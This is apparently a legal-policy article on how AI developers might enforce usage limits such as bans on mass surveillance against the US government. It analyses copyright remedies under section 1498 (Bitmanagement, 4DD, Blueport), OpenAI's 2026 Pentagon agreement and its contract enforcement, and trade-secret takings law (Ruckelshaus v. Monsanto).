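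Judge Pauline Newman agreed that the Navy had infringed but saw no license of any kind. Bitmanagement had hoped for wide installation, she wrote, "but not as a gift to the United States." In a footnote that later proved very important, the majority told the trial court how to calculate damages. Newman objected to the footnote, which addressed a subject neither side had argued.

### The remedy under section 1498(b)

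Under section 1498(b), when the United States infringes a copyright, the owner's "exclusive action" is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". As with patents under section 1498(a), the owner cannot get an injunction or sue an authorized contractor. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit repeated an earlier description of what the government takes as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". If the Navy had wanted to keep the program on every computer, Bitmanagement could not have stopped it.

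The statute gives copyright owners a minimum payment that patent owners do not get. In an ordinary copyright suit, an owner who cannot prove a loss may instead choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Against the United States, only the minimum statutory damages are available. The amount depends on the number of works, not the number of copies, so Bitmanagement could have claimed $750 for its one program, but it chose to prove its actual damages.

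### How the court arrived at $154,400

Bitmanagement wanted a fee for every copy. Its complaint asked for $596.3 million, based on the list price, but by 2022 it had lowered its claim to $155.4 million, or $259 for each of 600,000 copies. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2022), Judge Damich of the Court of Federal Claims counted 429,567 copies. He started with the 429,604 on the US network, subtracted 38 that the Navy had licenses for, and added one that it had given to a contractor. He left out 21 copies on computers overseas because section 1498 does not cover them.

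The number of copies then had almost no effect on the award. Under the footnote, Bitmanagement could not recover the cost of a seat license for each installation. Compensation had to reflect the Navy's "actual usage" beyond what its license allowed, at a price set by a hypothetical negotiation, the same method the claims court had used for Leesona's batteries. Damich set the date of the negotiation as July 18, 2013, when the infringement began.

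Damich first worked out how many people had used the program. The Navy had no usage records for the plugin, so the government's expert, David Kennedy, relied on the logs of SPIDERS 3D. They showed 224 users in one year and 187 in the next, but had no data for the first year of infringement. Kennedy estimated that year at 206 users, the average of the other two. Damich used 224 instead, because the Navy had expected demand to rise in the first months. The total was 635 users, or 597 after he subtracted the 38 licenses. The Navy had the burden of proving usage, but its missing records added only 18 users to the count, which cost it $3,600.

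Kennedy thought the two sides would have agreed on a price of $200, with Bitmanagement opening at $305, which the Navy had paid in 2012, and the Navy offering $75 to $100. Damich accepted this because he believed the Navy had the stronger bargaining position. Bitmanagement's sales had fallen by half in a year, to about €341,000. The Navy was one of its most important customers, and potential buyers were looking at a free alternative. In the company's favor, its program was the only available one that worked with SPIDERS 3D. Damich added 100 simultaneous-use licenses at $350 each because the two sides had discussed purchases of about that size.

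| Part of the award | Licenses | Price each | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users beyond the Navy's 38 licenses | 597 | $200 | $119,400 |
| Additional simultaneous-use licenses | 100 | $350 | $35,000 |
| Total, before compensation for delay | | | $154,400 |

The total comes to about 36 cents per infringing copy. On appeal, Bitmanagement reduced its demand to $85,913,400, or $200 for each of the 429,567 copies. The Federal Circuit affirmed the award in January 2025. It held that the law does not require payment for each copy, and that the evidence supported a price based mainly on use.

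Damich had written that he could have found a price of $10 a copy, or about $4.3 million, if the footnote, which nobody had briefed, had not ruled it out. The appeals court declined to decide whether the footnote bound him, because it thought he had reached the right result under its earlier cases. That reasoning is not wholly convincing, because the $10 figure had some basis in Bitmanagement's own dealings. The company had once authorized its reseller to offer the Navy 50,000 seats of a related program at that price, so the footnote may have cost it about $4 million.

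Bitmanagement also weakened its own case. Damich was "attracted to" the argument that the Navy benefited from having the program ready on every computer, but the company never put a price on that benefit and called no witness at the second trial. Few people used the program. SPIDERS 3D never recorded more than 36 uses in a day, so a working tracker with 38 licenses would probably not have turned anyone away.

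Unlike the Navy, which made many copies but used few of them, an agency that misused an AI model might make one copy and use it constantly. Payment based on use would then favor the developer. If a single set of weights sorted a billion intercepted messages, a fee per message would come to far more than a fee per copy. But the developer would have to prove how much the agency had used the model, and the agency would hold the usage logs.

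A court would also have to decide what permission for the forbidden use was worth. If analysts with valid licenses switched from translation to surveillance, the number of users would not change, so the developer would have to show that permission for surveillance costs extra. It might have no sales to prove this, because it refuses to sell that permission. The government could cite rival developers that accept an "any lawful use" term. If they charge nothing more for it, the royalty could be very small.

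### The same method in a larger case

The claims court has since used a hypothetical negotiation in a case involving far more money. The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) concerned TETRA, software that the Pentagon licensed in 2013 to connect military and veterans' health records. The license allowed one backup copy. TETRA could detect unauthorized copying, but the feature posed a security risk on the government's networks, so the government was responsible for monitoring its own copying. The government's contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies.

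When TETRA's owner, 4DD, complained, the government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for 168 extra processor cores, the unit in which 4DD priced the main part of the software. During the negotiations, an official ordered all the copies at a government test center deleted, and the government did not tell 4DD about those copies. The Court of Federal Claims later found that the true excess was 290,334 cores. It wrote that officials had "tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence" and ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions.

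At the prices 4DD had charged or advertised, the government would have owed $3 billion to $5 billion. The trial court awarded $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved the use of a hypothetical negotiation to set damages, even though the parties had negotiated real prices for the same software, because the license had not been meant for this kind of copying. It sent the award back for two other reasons. The trial judge had assumed that the hypothetical negotiators knew the Pentagon would later abandon TETRA, which nobody could have foreseen. He had also based part of the award on the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement, which is not available against the government.

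4DD may therefore get more, but probably nothing close to its contract prices. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) says the government is "often well-positioned to win" the hypothetical negotiation. According to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026), 4DD had asked for a rehearing by early September, arguing that two real negotiations had already established the software's value.

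The case also shows that an agency can have a legitimate security reason to disable a developer's tracking, and that the developer must then trust the agency to report its own violations. 4DD found out within months that something was wrong, but it learned about the deleted copies only after it sued.

### Breaking a technical lock: Blueport

A developer that hands over its weights might add a lock, such as an expiry date or a license check. Private customers who break the lock can face a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute that forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. The Federal Circuit held in *Blueport Company, LLC v. United States* (2008) that this claim cannot be brought against the United States.

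Mark Davenport, an Air Force technical sergeant, taught himself to program and wrote software at home for managing the service's personnel data. He gave it to his colleagues for free. He later added an expiry date to each version, so that users had to download the next one. The Air Force decided that it relied on him too much and asked for the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. When he refused, his superiors threatened to demote him and cut his pay. He transferred his rights to a company, Blueport, which offered the Air Force a license. The Air Force turned it down and had a contractor alter the program's machine code to extend the expiry date.

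Blueport sued for copyright infringement and for breaking the lock. The copyright claim failed because section 1498(b) does not let a government employee sue if he was in a position to influence the government's use of the work, and Blueport had only the rights that Davenport could give it. This restriction would rarely affect an outside developer.

The DMCA claim failed because Congress had not clearly agreed to let the government be sued under that statute. The DMCA bars any "person" from circumventing a lock, and the court would not read that word to include the government. The Tucker Act did not allow the claim either, because the DMCA gives nobody a right to money from the government and sends its claims to the district courts. Nor did section 1498(b), which covers copyright infringement, because breaking a lock is a separate wrong.

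If breaking a digital lock is not copyright infringement, section 1498(b) does not obviously protect a contractor that breaks one for the government. The court in *Blueport* did not decide this, because the company had sued only the United States. A developer suing a contractor would still face a serious obstacle, because the DMCA exempts lawfully authorized intelligence and investigative work, including work by government contractors. That exemption covers much of what a ban on surveillance is meant to prevent.

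### Is a ban on a purpose a condition?

Suppose a developer delivers its weights to an agency under a license that forbids mass surveillance, and the agency uses them for mass surveillance anyway. Assume for now that copyright protects the weights. The developer has an infringement claim only if the ban is a condition of the license rather than a covenant.

*Bitmanagement* helps the developer because it shows that a limit on use can be a license condition if the permission to copy depends on it. The Flexera tracking software limited how many people could use the program, and use is not among a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The Navy's breach still made its copying infringement, because its permission to copy depended on the tracking. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on video-game bots supports the opposite conclusion, but it does not bind the Court of Federal Claims.

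The developer would still have to overcome the presumption that terms are covenants. The Federal Circuit inferred a condition in 2021 because Bitmanagement had no commercial reason to allow free mass copying without Flexera. An agency that pays for a model gives the developer a commercial reason to deliver it even without a ban on surveillance. The developer should therefore state in the license that permission to copy the weights extends only to the permitted purposes. It could also offer evidence that it would have refused the sale without the ban. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand to drop its two prohibitions would be good evidence of this.

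Timing is a harder problem, because the Navy broke the Flexera condition when it made each copy, while an agency might install a model in January to translate documents and start using it for surveillance in June. The agency would have had permission when it made the January copy. The developer could argue that the agency lost that permission in June, or that it made new copies for the forbidden purpose, but neither argument is as simple as the one Bitmanagement won with.

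A developer could reduce this problem by imitating the Navy's arrangement more closely and licensing installation only on machines that run a specified filter or logging program from the start. If the agency installed the model without that program, every copy would infringe, and the developer would not have to prove what the agency had used the model for. The agency might refuse such a term for the same security reasons that TETRA's copy detection was disabled.

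The developer's own staff could also undo the limits in its written terms. The Navy's written purchases covered a fixed number of seats, yet the courts inferred a much broader license from friendly emails. The written contracts did not prevent this, partly because the Navy bought through a reseller and not directly from Bitmanagement. A developer that supplies an agency through a cloud company is in much the same position. If its engineers willingly help the agency set up a use that the policy forbids, a court may infer that the developer allowed it.

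### What the agency copies

Copyright gives very little protection to a developer that offers only hosted access, because the agency never copies the weights. Under the reasoning in Damich's 2019 ruling, a use that violates the policy is not infringement unless it also violates one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The agency does copy the model's answers, but Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally claim no ownership of those.

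A contractor that runs the model for the agency on a classified cloud does copy the weights, and it could infringe by exceeding its license. But if the contractor had the government's authorization or consent, the developer could again sue only the United States.

An agency that has its own copy of a model's weights copies them again whenever it installs them on a new machine. Training the model further may also create a new version, which could infringe the owner's exclusive right to adapt the work. Even if the agency installs the model only once, it has to load the weights into a computer's working memory to run the model. Courts can treat such temporary copies as infringing, but the owner may recover nothing for them. The trial court in 4DD's case set the price of the copies in working memory at $0.

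The government may have a defense if it owns its copy of the model. Copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the copies needed to run it, along with a backup. The government raised this defense against 4DD. PubKGroup, a publisher that covers government contracting, reports that the court rejected it because the government had licensed the software and did not own it. A developer that wants to keep its copyright claims should therefore license its weights and avoid any wording that suggests a sale.

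### Whether weights have copyright

All of this assumes that copyright protects the weights, which it may not. Bitmanagement never had to argue the point, because people had written its program. Section 1498(b) applies only to a "work protected under the copyright laws". If weights are not such a work, the developer cannot recover even the $750 minimum, and the DMCA does not protect technical locks on them.

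Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, because they regard weights as a method of operation with no human author. The objection about methods is easier to answer. The Copyright Act protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result, and Henderson and Lemley themselves describe weights as an artifact that sets out "the series of instructions that convert inputs into outputs." Every program performs a function, and copyright can protect one way of writing it as long as others may perform the same function in their own way. Two training runs that begin from different random numbers can produce different weights with similar abilities, so copyright in one set would leave competitors free to train another.

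But that answer strengthens the doubt about authorship. If the differences between two sets of weights come from random numbers, they do not look like anybody's creative choices. A developer could respond by comparing a model to a photograph. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Developers also make choices when they select the training data, write examples of good answers and adjust the training until the model behaves as they want.

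The comparison is limited because anyone can see the photographer's choices in the portrait, while nobody chose the individual numbers in a model or could say what most of them express. The choices are easier to recognize in the model's behavior, but behavior is closer to what a program does than to how someone wrote it. Henderson and Lemley probably have the stronger argument on authorship, though a court could reasonably disagree, especially about a model that people had shaped with a large body of their own writing.

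A developer has a safer claim over the ordinary code that comes with the weights. If an agency copied that code in breach of a condition, the developer could sue over the code alone. But the court would then base compensation only on the code, which is likely to be worth much less than the model.

Suing over the weights would also be risky for the developer. The government could argue that copyright does not protect weights, and if it won, any private company that later copied the developer's model could cite the decision as precedent. Few developers would take that risk for an award calculated the way Bitmanagement's was.

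## Contract: suing over the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

A developer does not need copyright in its model weights to sue for breach of contract. If the Pentagon promises not to use a model for surveillance and then uses it for that, it has broken the promise whatever the legal status of the weights. OpenAI obtained promises of roughly this kind on February 27, 2026, and has published part of their wording.

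### What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed

The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI announced its deal hours after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic for keeping its usage limits.

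OpenAI described the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language it quoted is more permissive. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system is barred from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from taking over other decisions only where the same authorities require human approval. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and an executive order, and may not include "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

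Each limit therefore depends on a rule outside the contract. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. A weapon that satisfied the directive would probably not break the contract, although OpenAI's public red line makes no exception for such weapons. Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, concludes that this wording leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits.

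OpenAI also relies on technical protections. It runs the models only in the cloud and keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around them. Its staff with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide. But a model on a distant server can still propose targets, as Claude reportedly did in the 2026 Iran campaign.

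After employees and customers objected, OpenAI announced more contract language on March 2. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the Pentagon buys. The earlier text mentioned only "private information", which, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), would have let the Pentagon use location and browsing records from data brokers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the change significantly improved the surveillance terms but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

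OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance may not cover OpenAI's other military work, because a limit in one agreement does not automatically apply to another. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a separate $3.5 million agreement with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. A former commander of that branch, who ran the NSA at the same time, now sits on OpenAI's board.

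It is unclear whether the March language became part of the contract. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had not formally signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated the language with an undersecretary and announced it on social media, but it binds the Pentagon only if an official with actual authority to bind the United States adopted it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), when it refused to let farmers rely on a local agent's assurance that the government had insured their wheat.

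The arrangement has since grown. In May, the Department of War named OpenAI among eight companies supplying AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use" (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its tools for unclassified work on August 31.

In September, OpenAI told reporters that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but its statement did not mention the March language. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contract papers, which the reporters had sued for. A February 27 amendment includes a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released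 their classified-network agreements, so OpenAI's terms may not be unusual.

### An "other transaction"

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Congress also lets the Pentagon sign research and prototype agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most of those rules. OpenAI did not say which type it had signed. The released papers suggest that the February deal amended a prototype agreement from June 2025. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the procurement record, classifies that earlier agreement as an other transaction.

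Under an ordinary procurement contract, OpenAI's usual terms would have had a good chance of binding the Pentagon. FAR 12.212 requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licenses that sellers customarily offer the public, if those licenses are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Under the Pentagon's supplement, DFARS 227.7202, the government gets only the rights in the license and must negotiate for any others. In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), the board that hears Pentagon contract appeals held the Army to the license terms of a translation program even though the contracting officer had not seen them. The terms OpenAI offers federal customers through the reseller Carahsoft forbid any use that violates "OpenAI Policies", so a sale on those terms would make the usage policy part of the contract.

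These rules have two weaknesses for a developer. Their drafters had installed software in mind, so it is less clear how well the rules fit a hosted service. The more serious weakness is the exception for the government's needs. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A contracting officer could cite the memo as proof that a license with a usage policy does not meet the Pentagon's needs.

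An other transaction has no default license terms, so OpenAI's usage policy applies only if the parties wrote it in. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply. It requires an ordinary contractor to submit its claim to the contracting officer before appealing. Tillipman notes that the parties may copy this procedure or create their own. OpenAI could probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, because the Tucker Act covers any express contract with the United States, not only procurement contracts.

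### Showing a breach and cutting off the service

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records from a data broker and uses OpenAI's model to identify Americans who attended a protest. OpenAI would call this domestic surveillance. If an authorized official never adopted the March language, the Pentagon could answer that records sold openly are not "private information". If the language does apply, the Pentagon could argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean watching people over time, not running a single search about one day. It could also say that it was looking for foreign agents and identified the Americans only incidentally. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the word "intentionally" may leave almost nothing prohibited. The protest search probably breaches the March language, but a court could reasonably disagree.

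OpenAI's quickest response would be to stop serving the office. OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the government violated it, "as with any contract". Federal contractors have less freedom to stop work than this implies, because the standard disputes clause requires them to keep working while a dispute is pending.

The clause has a gap that might help a developer. The standard duty to keep working covers only claims "arising under" the contract, which the FAR defines as those that another clause in the contract can resolve, and not other claims "relating to" it. Unless the Pentagon had chosen a broader version of the clause that covers both, OpenAI's claim would probably fall outside the duty, because few contracts contain a clause that compensates the supplier for a forbidden use. OpenAI could then rely on the general rule that a serious breach by one side excuses the other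 from performing. But if a judge later found no serious breach, OpenAI would be the party at fault, and the Pentagon could charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

Software licensors have had less freedom to respond to a breach when they sell through the civilian General Services Administration (GSA). In 2018 the GSA adopted terms that forbid a software licensor to suspend the government's rights on its own initiative. A licensor that believes an agency has breached the license must keep performing and file a claim.

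In an other transaction, the right to suspend depends on what the parties negotiated, and OpenAI may have negotiated favorable terms. But ending the agreement withdraws the model from every user, including those who kept to the limits, and it happens after the surveillance has taken place.

The safety stack is more precise, because OpenAI can use it to block only the forbidden requests. It also works without a judge, which probably makes it the company's best protection. But its legal basis is uncertain. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon could say OpenAI broke the promise of "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI would point to the "full discretion" it says it retained over the safety stack. Tillipman considers it unresolved which provision would control. She quotes Altman telling employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even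 if our safety stack annoys them".

Under an ordinary federal contract, the Pentagon can also terminate "for convenience" at any time. It then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected from the remaining work. Courts intervene only if the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, which is hard to prove. Other transaction agreements can contain a similar clause. A developer that objects to a forbidden use may therefore lose the remaining work and have no claim for it.

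### Asking a judge to enforce the limit

If OpenAI could not or would not cut off the service, it would need a court order, which it probably would not get. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot grant one, and a district court would apply the test from *Megapulse v. Lewis*, which is based on the source of the plaintiff's right. Megapulse, which had developed radio-navigation equipment, passed that test when it sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The D.C. Circuit let the case proceed because the company relied on its ownership of the data and on the Trade Secrets Act, not on its contract. OpenAI would probably fail the test because its right to forbid surveillance comes only from its contract with the Pentagon.

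Suing the responsible official instead would probably fail under *Larson*, the dispute over surplus coal, because breaking a contract does not by itself exceed an official's powers.

The Supreme Court's 2025 order in *Department of Education v. California* makes the district court an even less promising place to sue. The states had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act rather than breach of their grant agreements, but the majority still thought the case probably belonged in the claims court. A plaintiff therefore cannot count on avoiding the claims court by citing a statute. OpenAI would also gain little by pointing out that its agreement is not a procurement contract, since the grants were not procurement contracts either.

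In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, Justice Barrett distinguished individual grants from general guidance, which leaves a narrow opening. By analogy, a developer might challenge Hegseth's January memo in district court and bring its claim about a particular use in the claims court. Winning the challenge to the memo would remove an instruction about how to write contracts and make purchases, but it would not stop the office that was identifying protesters.

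The protesters might have a better claim to an injunction, because their rights under the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes do not come from OpenAI's contract. But they would have to show that the government had watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending".

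### What the broken promise is worth

OpenAI would be left with a claim for money. Courts usually presume that a breach of contract entitles the injured party to damages, but that presumption can fail if the agreement has nothing to do with money. In *Holmes v. United States* (2011), a former Navy employee claimed that the Navy had broken a promise to clean up his personnel record. The Federal Circuit let him seek damages because the promise was meant to protect his chances of future employment. OpenAI would have to argue that its limits similarly protect its business. An agreement stating that a breach entitles OpenAI to damages would be safer.

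The normal measure is expectation damages, which put the injured party in the position it would have reached if the other side had kept its promise:

damages = OpenAI's position if the Pentagon had kept the limit − OpenAI's actual position

The Pentagon announced the 2025 agreement as worth $200 million, but HigherGov's copy of the record, last updated in March 2026, shows only $1,999,999 formally committed. In a hypothetical case based on that figure, the Pentagon has paid a flat fee of $2 million in full, running the service costs OpenAI $1.5 million, and the protest searches add $20,000 in computing costs.

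| | Limit kept | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's payment | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| OpenAI's cost of running the service | $1,500,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Left for OpenAI | $500,000 | $480,000 |

OpenAI's damages are $20,000. If the Pentagon paid for each request instead, the searches would bring in extra revenue, and the breach might leave OpenAI better off. The other $198 million does not add to the damages, because a ceiling limits what the Pentagon may spend without committing it to spend that much.

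A hypothetical license fee would give a larger figure. If permission for surveillance added 10 percent to the price, the fee would be $200,000 on the $2 million that the Pentagon committed. The claims court used such a fee in *Bitmanagement*, but in that case section 1498 required it to value a right that the government had taken. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and a developer that would never have sold the permission has not lost a sale. OpenAI could reply that it accepted a lower price in return for the limit, and that the fee measures the discount it gave for a promise the government did not keep.

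The government would dispute the 10 percent. It could point out that all four companies with prototype agreements in 2025 received the same $200 million ceiling, even though Anthropic maintains that its contracts never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That evidence is weak because the companies agreed to those ceilings before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms. But OpenAI would still need evidence that customers pay more for broader permission, and public records contain none.

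A court could in theory base an award on the Pentagon's gain rather than OpenAI's loss. The government won this kind of remedy in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), where the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his profits from a book he had published without submitting it for the review he had promised. The Court reasoned that the harm from such a breach generally cannot be quantified and that nominal damages would deter nobody. OpenAI could argue that its own loss is also impossible to quantify. But the Court relied on Snepp's position of trust, which a customer does not normally have, and surveillance produces no profits for the Pentagon to hand over.

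The company's largest real loss might be to its reputation. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after OpenAI announced the deal. If news of the protest searches led 100,000 subscribers to cancel a $20 monthly plan for three months, OpenAI would lose $6 million in revenue. It would have to prove that they left because of the breach, which would be difficult because customers had already left in 2026 over the agreement itself, before anyone had accused the Pentagon of breaking it. The Federal Circuit has also been reluctant to award profits lost on other business. In *Wells Fargo Bank v. United States* (1996), it held that a bank could not recover profits on loans it might have made if the government had honored a loan guarantee, because those profits were too remote.

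The parties could avoid these problems by agreeing on damages in advance, for example $5 million for each proven breach. Courts enforce such clauses when the loss is hard to estimate, as it is for a forbidden use, and the figure is reasonable. They refuse to enforce penalties. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court struck down a charge in a wartime contract for dried eggs because the delay it punished could not have cost the government anything. The Pentagon would argue that charging $5 million for a search that costs OpenAI $20,000 is also a penalty. OpenAI should therefore explain in the contract how it expects a breach to hurt its sales and recruitment.

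A charge for forbidden uses would also have to comply with the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The contract would therefore need to cap what the Pentagon could owe, and the Pentagon would have to set that amount aside. If the charge were fixed, officials would know what a forbidden use costs, and an office with a large enough budget could decide that the surveillance was worth $5 million.

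### When the law changes

The Pentagon might admit that it had used the model in a way the agreement once forbade, but argue that the law had changed. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that the old standards therefore still apply. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, question this, pointing to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law".

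The published wording gives OpenAI little support. Only the weapons directive is cited with a date of issue, January 25, 2023, and the sentence that cites it concerns testing. The ban on independently directing weapons applies wherever policy "requires human control", but gives no date for that policy. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. OpenAI may have stronger language in the unpublished part.

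If the contract does freeze the old rules, the government has two special defenses. The first, the sovereign acts doctrine, protects it as a contractor from the effects of general measures it takes as a government. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. The government's railroad administration then stopped shipping silk by freight, and the price fell before his silk arrived. The Supreme Court held that the government owed him no damages because the restriction applied to the public at large.

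Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts will not read a contract as giving up the government's power to make law unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The Pentagon could argue that a promise to follow the 2023 weapons policy forever would restrict its power to set policy, and that the agreement does not make such a promise clearly enough.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) limits both defenses. During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and several acquirers could no longer meet their capital requirements. The Supreme Court held the government liable. Justice David Souter reasoned in the lead opinion that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply because the institutions wanted only compensation for the change and were not trying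 to stop Congress from making it. Only four justices took that view, while three others would have applied the doctrine but thought the promise was clear enough to satisfy it.

Under Souter's reasoning, OpenAI could claim damages if the Pentagon relied on a new weapons policy, because damages would leave the Pentagon free to adopt the policy and follow it using another company's model. An injunction would look more like a restriction on government power.

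Souter also wrote that the sovereign acts defense fails if the government changed the law largely to escape its own contracts. Even a general measure excuses the government only if it makes performance impossible, which would be hard to show here. If the president ordered every agency to search for foreign agents at home, the Pentagon could obey without OpenAI's model, because it has agreements with seven other companies. Both defenses are therefore weaker against a usage limit than they first appear, at least when the developer asks only for money.

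### Proof from classified systems

OpenAI first has to find out about the breach. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI should be better placed to know, because it runs filters on the traffic and has engineers with security clearances inside the military. Those engineers may see the protest searches, but they cannot lawfully describe them to colleagues or lawyers who lack clearance, and the lawyers cannot put them in a public complaint.

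The government can also withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and blamed the contractors for the delays. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. Courts could not decide whether that was true without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the suit began. The government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had already paid, and the contractors could not collect more. If the same happened to OpenAI, it would keep its fee and receive no damages.

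Outsiders cannot establish what the parties promised. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI insists that it was a draft and that the final agreement does not contain the phrase. OpenAI could use its own copy to prove the terms to a judge, but its employees and customers have to take its word for them.

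A developer could ask for better terms before it signs. Because an other transaction lets the parties write their own dispute procedure, the agreement could require the Pentagon to preserve usage logs, presume a breach if the logs are missing, and provide for disputes to go to an arbitrator with a security clearance. The Pentagon has little reason to accept these terms from one supplier while the other seven are available.

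## Trade secrets: taking model weights

Section 1498 covers patents and copyrights but not trade secrets, which are the main legal protection for model weights. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains why AI companies rely on secrecy. Copyright may not cover weights. Patents suit inventions that an applicant can define precisely, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Trade secret law protects all of this, but only while it stays secret.

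A developer whose weights the government takes therefore has no statutory right to "reasonable and entire compensation" and must rely on the Takings Clause. The federal trade secrets statute that companies use against each other does not help, because it exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. The lack of a statute covering government use of trade secrets also hurts the government. In *Crozier*, the Supreme Court treated the 1910 patent act as Congress's authorization for the Army to use Krupp's inventions, but no statute gives officials a similar general power over trade secrets.

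### Monsanto's pesticide data

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data to review a rival's application. It also let the agency disclose much of the data to the public. The company that submitted data on a new active ingredient had exclusive use of it for ten years. For most other data, the rival had to offer compensation during the first 15 years, and an arbitrator would set the amount if the companies could not agree. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the new rules.

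In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Justice Harry Blackmun relied on Missouri law, which protected trade secrets, because state law defines most property. He added that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, much like other property. The EPA argued that the federal registration scheme overrode any rights Monsanto had under state law. Blackmun answered that if Congress can override state property law in this way, the Takings Clause "has lost all vitality".

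Whether the EPA had taken this property depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute contained no promise about test data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. From then until September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from disclosing them or using them for a rival without the company's consent. Breaking that "explicit governmental guarantee" could be a taking. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted data in return for permission to sell its products, so it was not a taking when the EPA applied those terms.

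Monsanto also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The majority did not regard the Act as a promise to the company. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, reasoning that a criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision did. Her objection is hard to answer, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it. The Act also does not restrict how an agency uses a secret internally.

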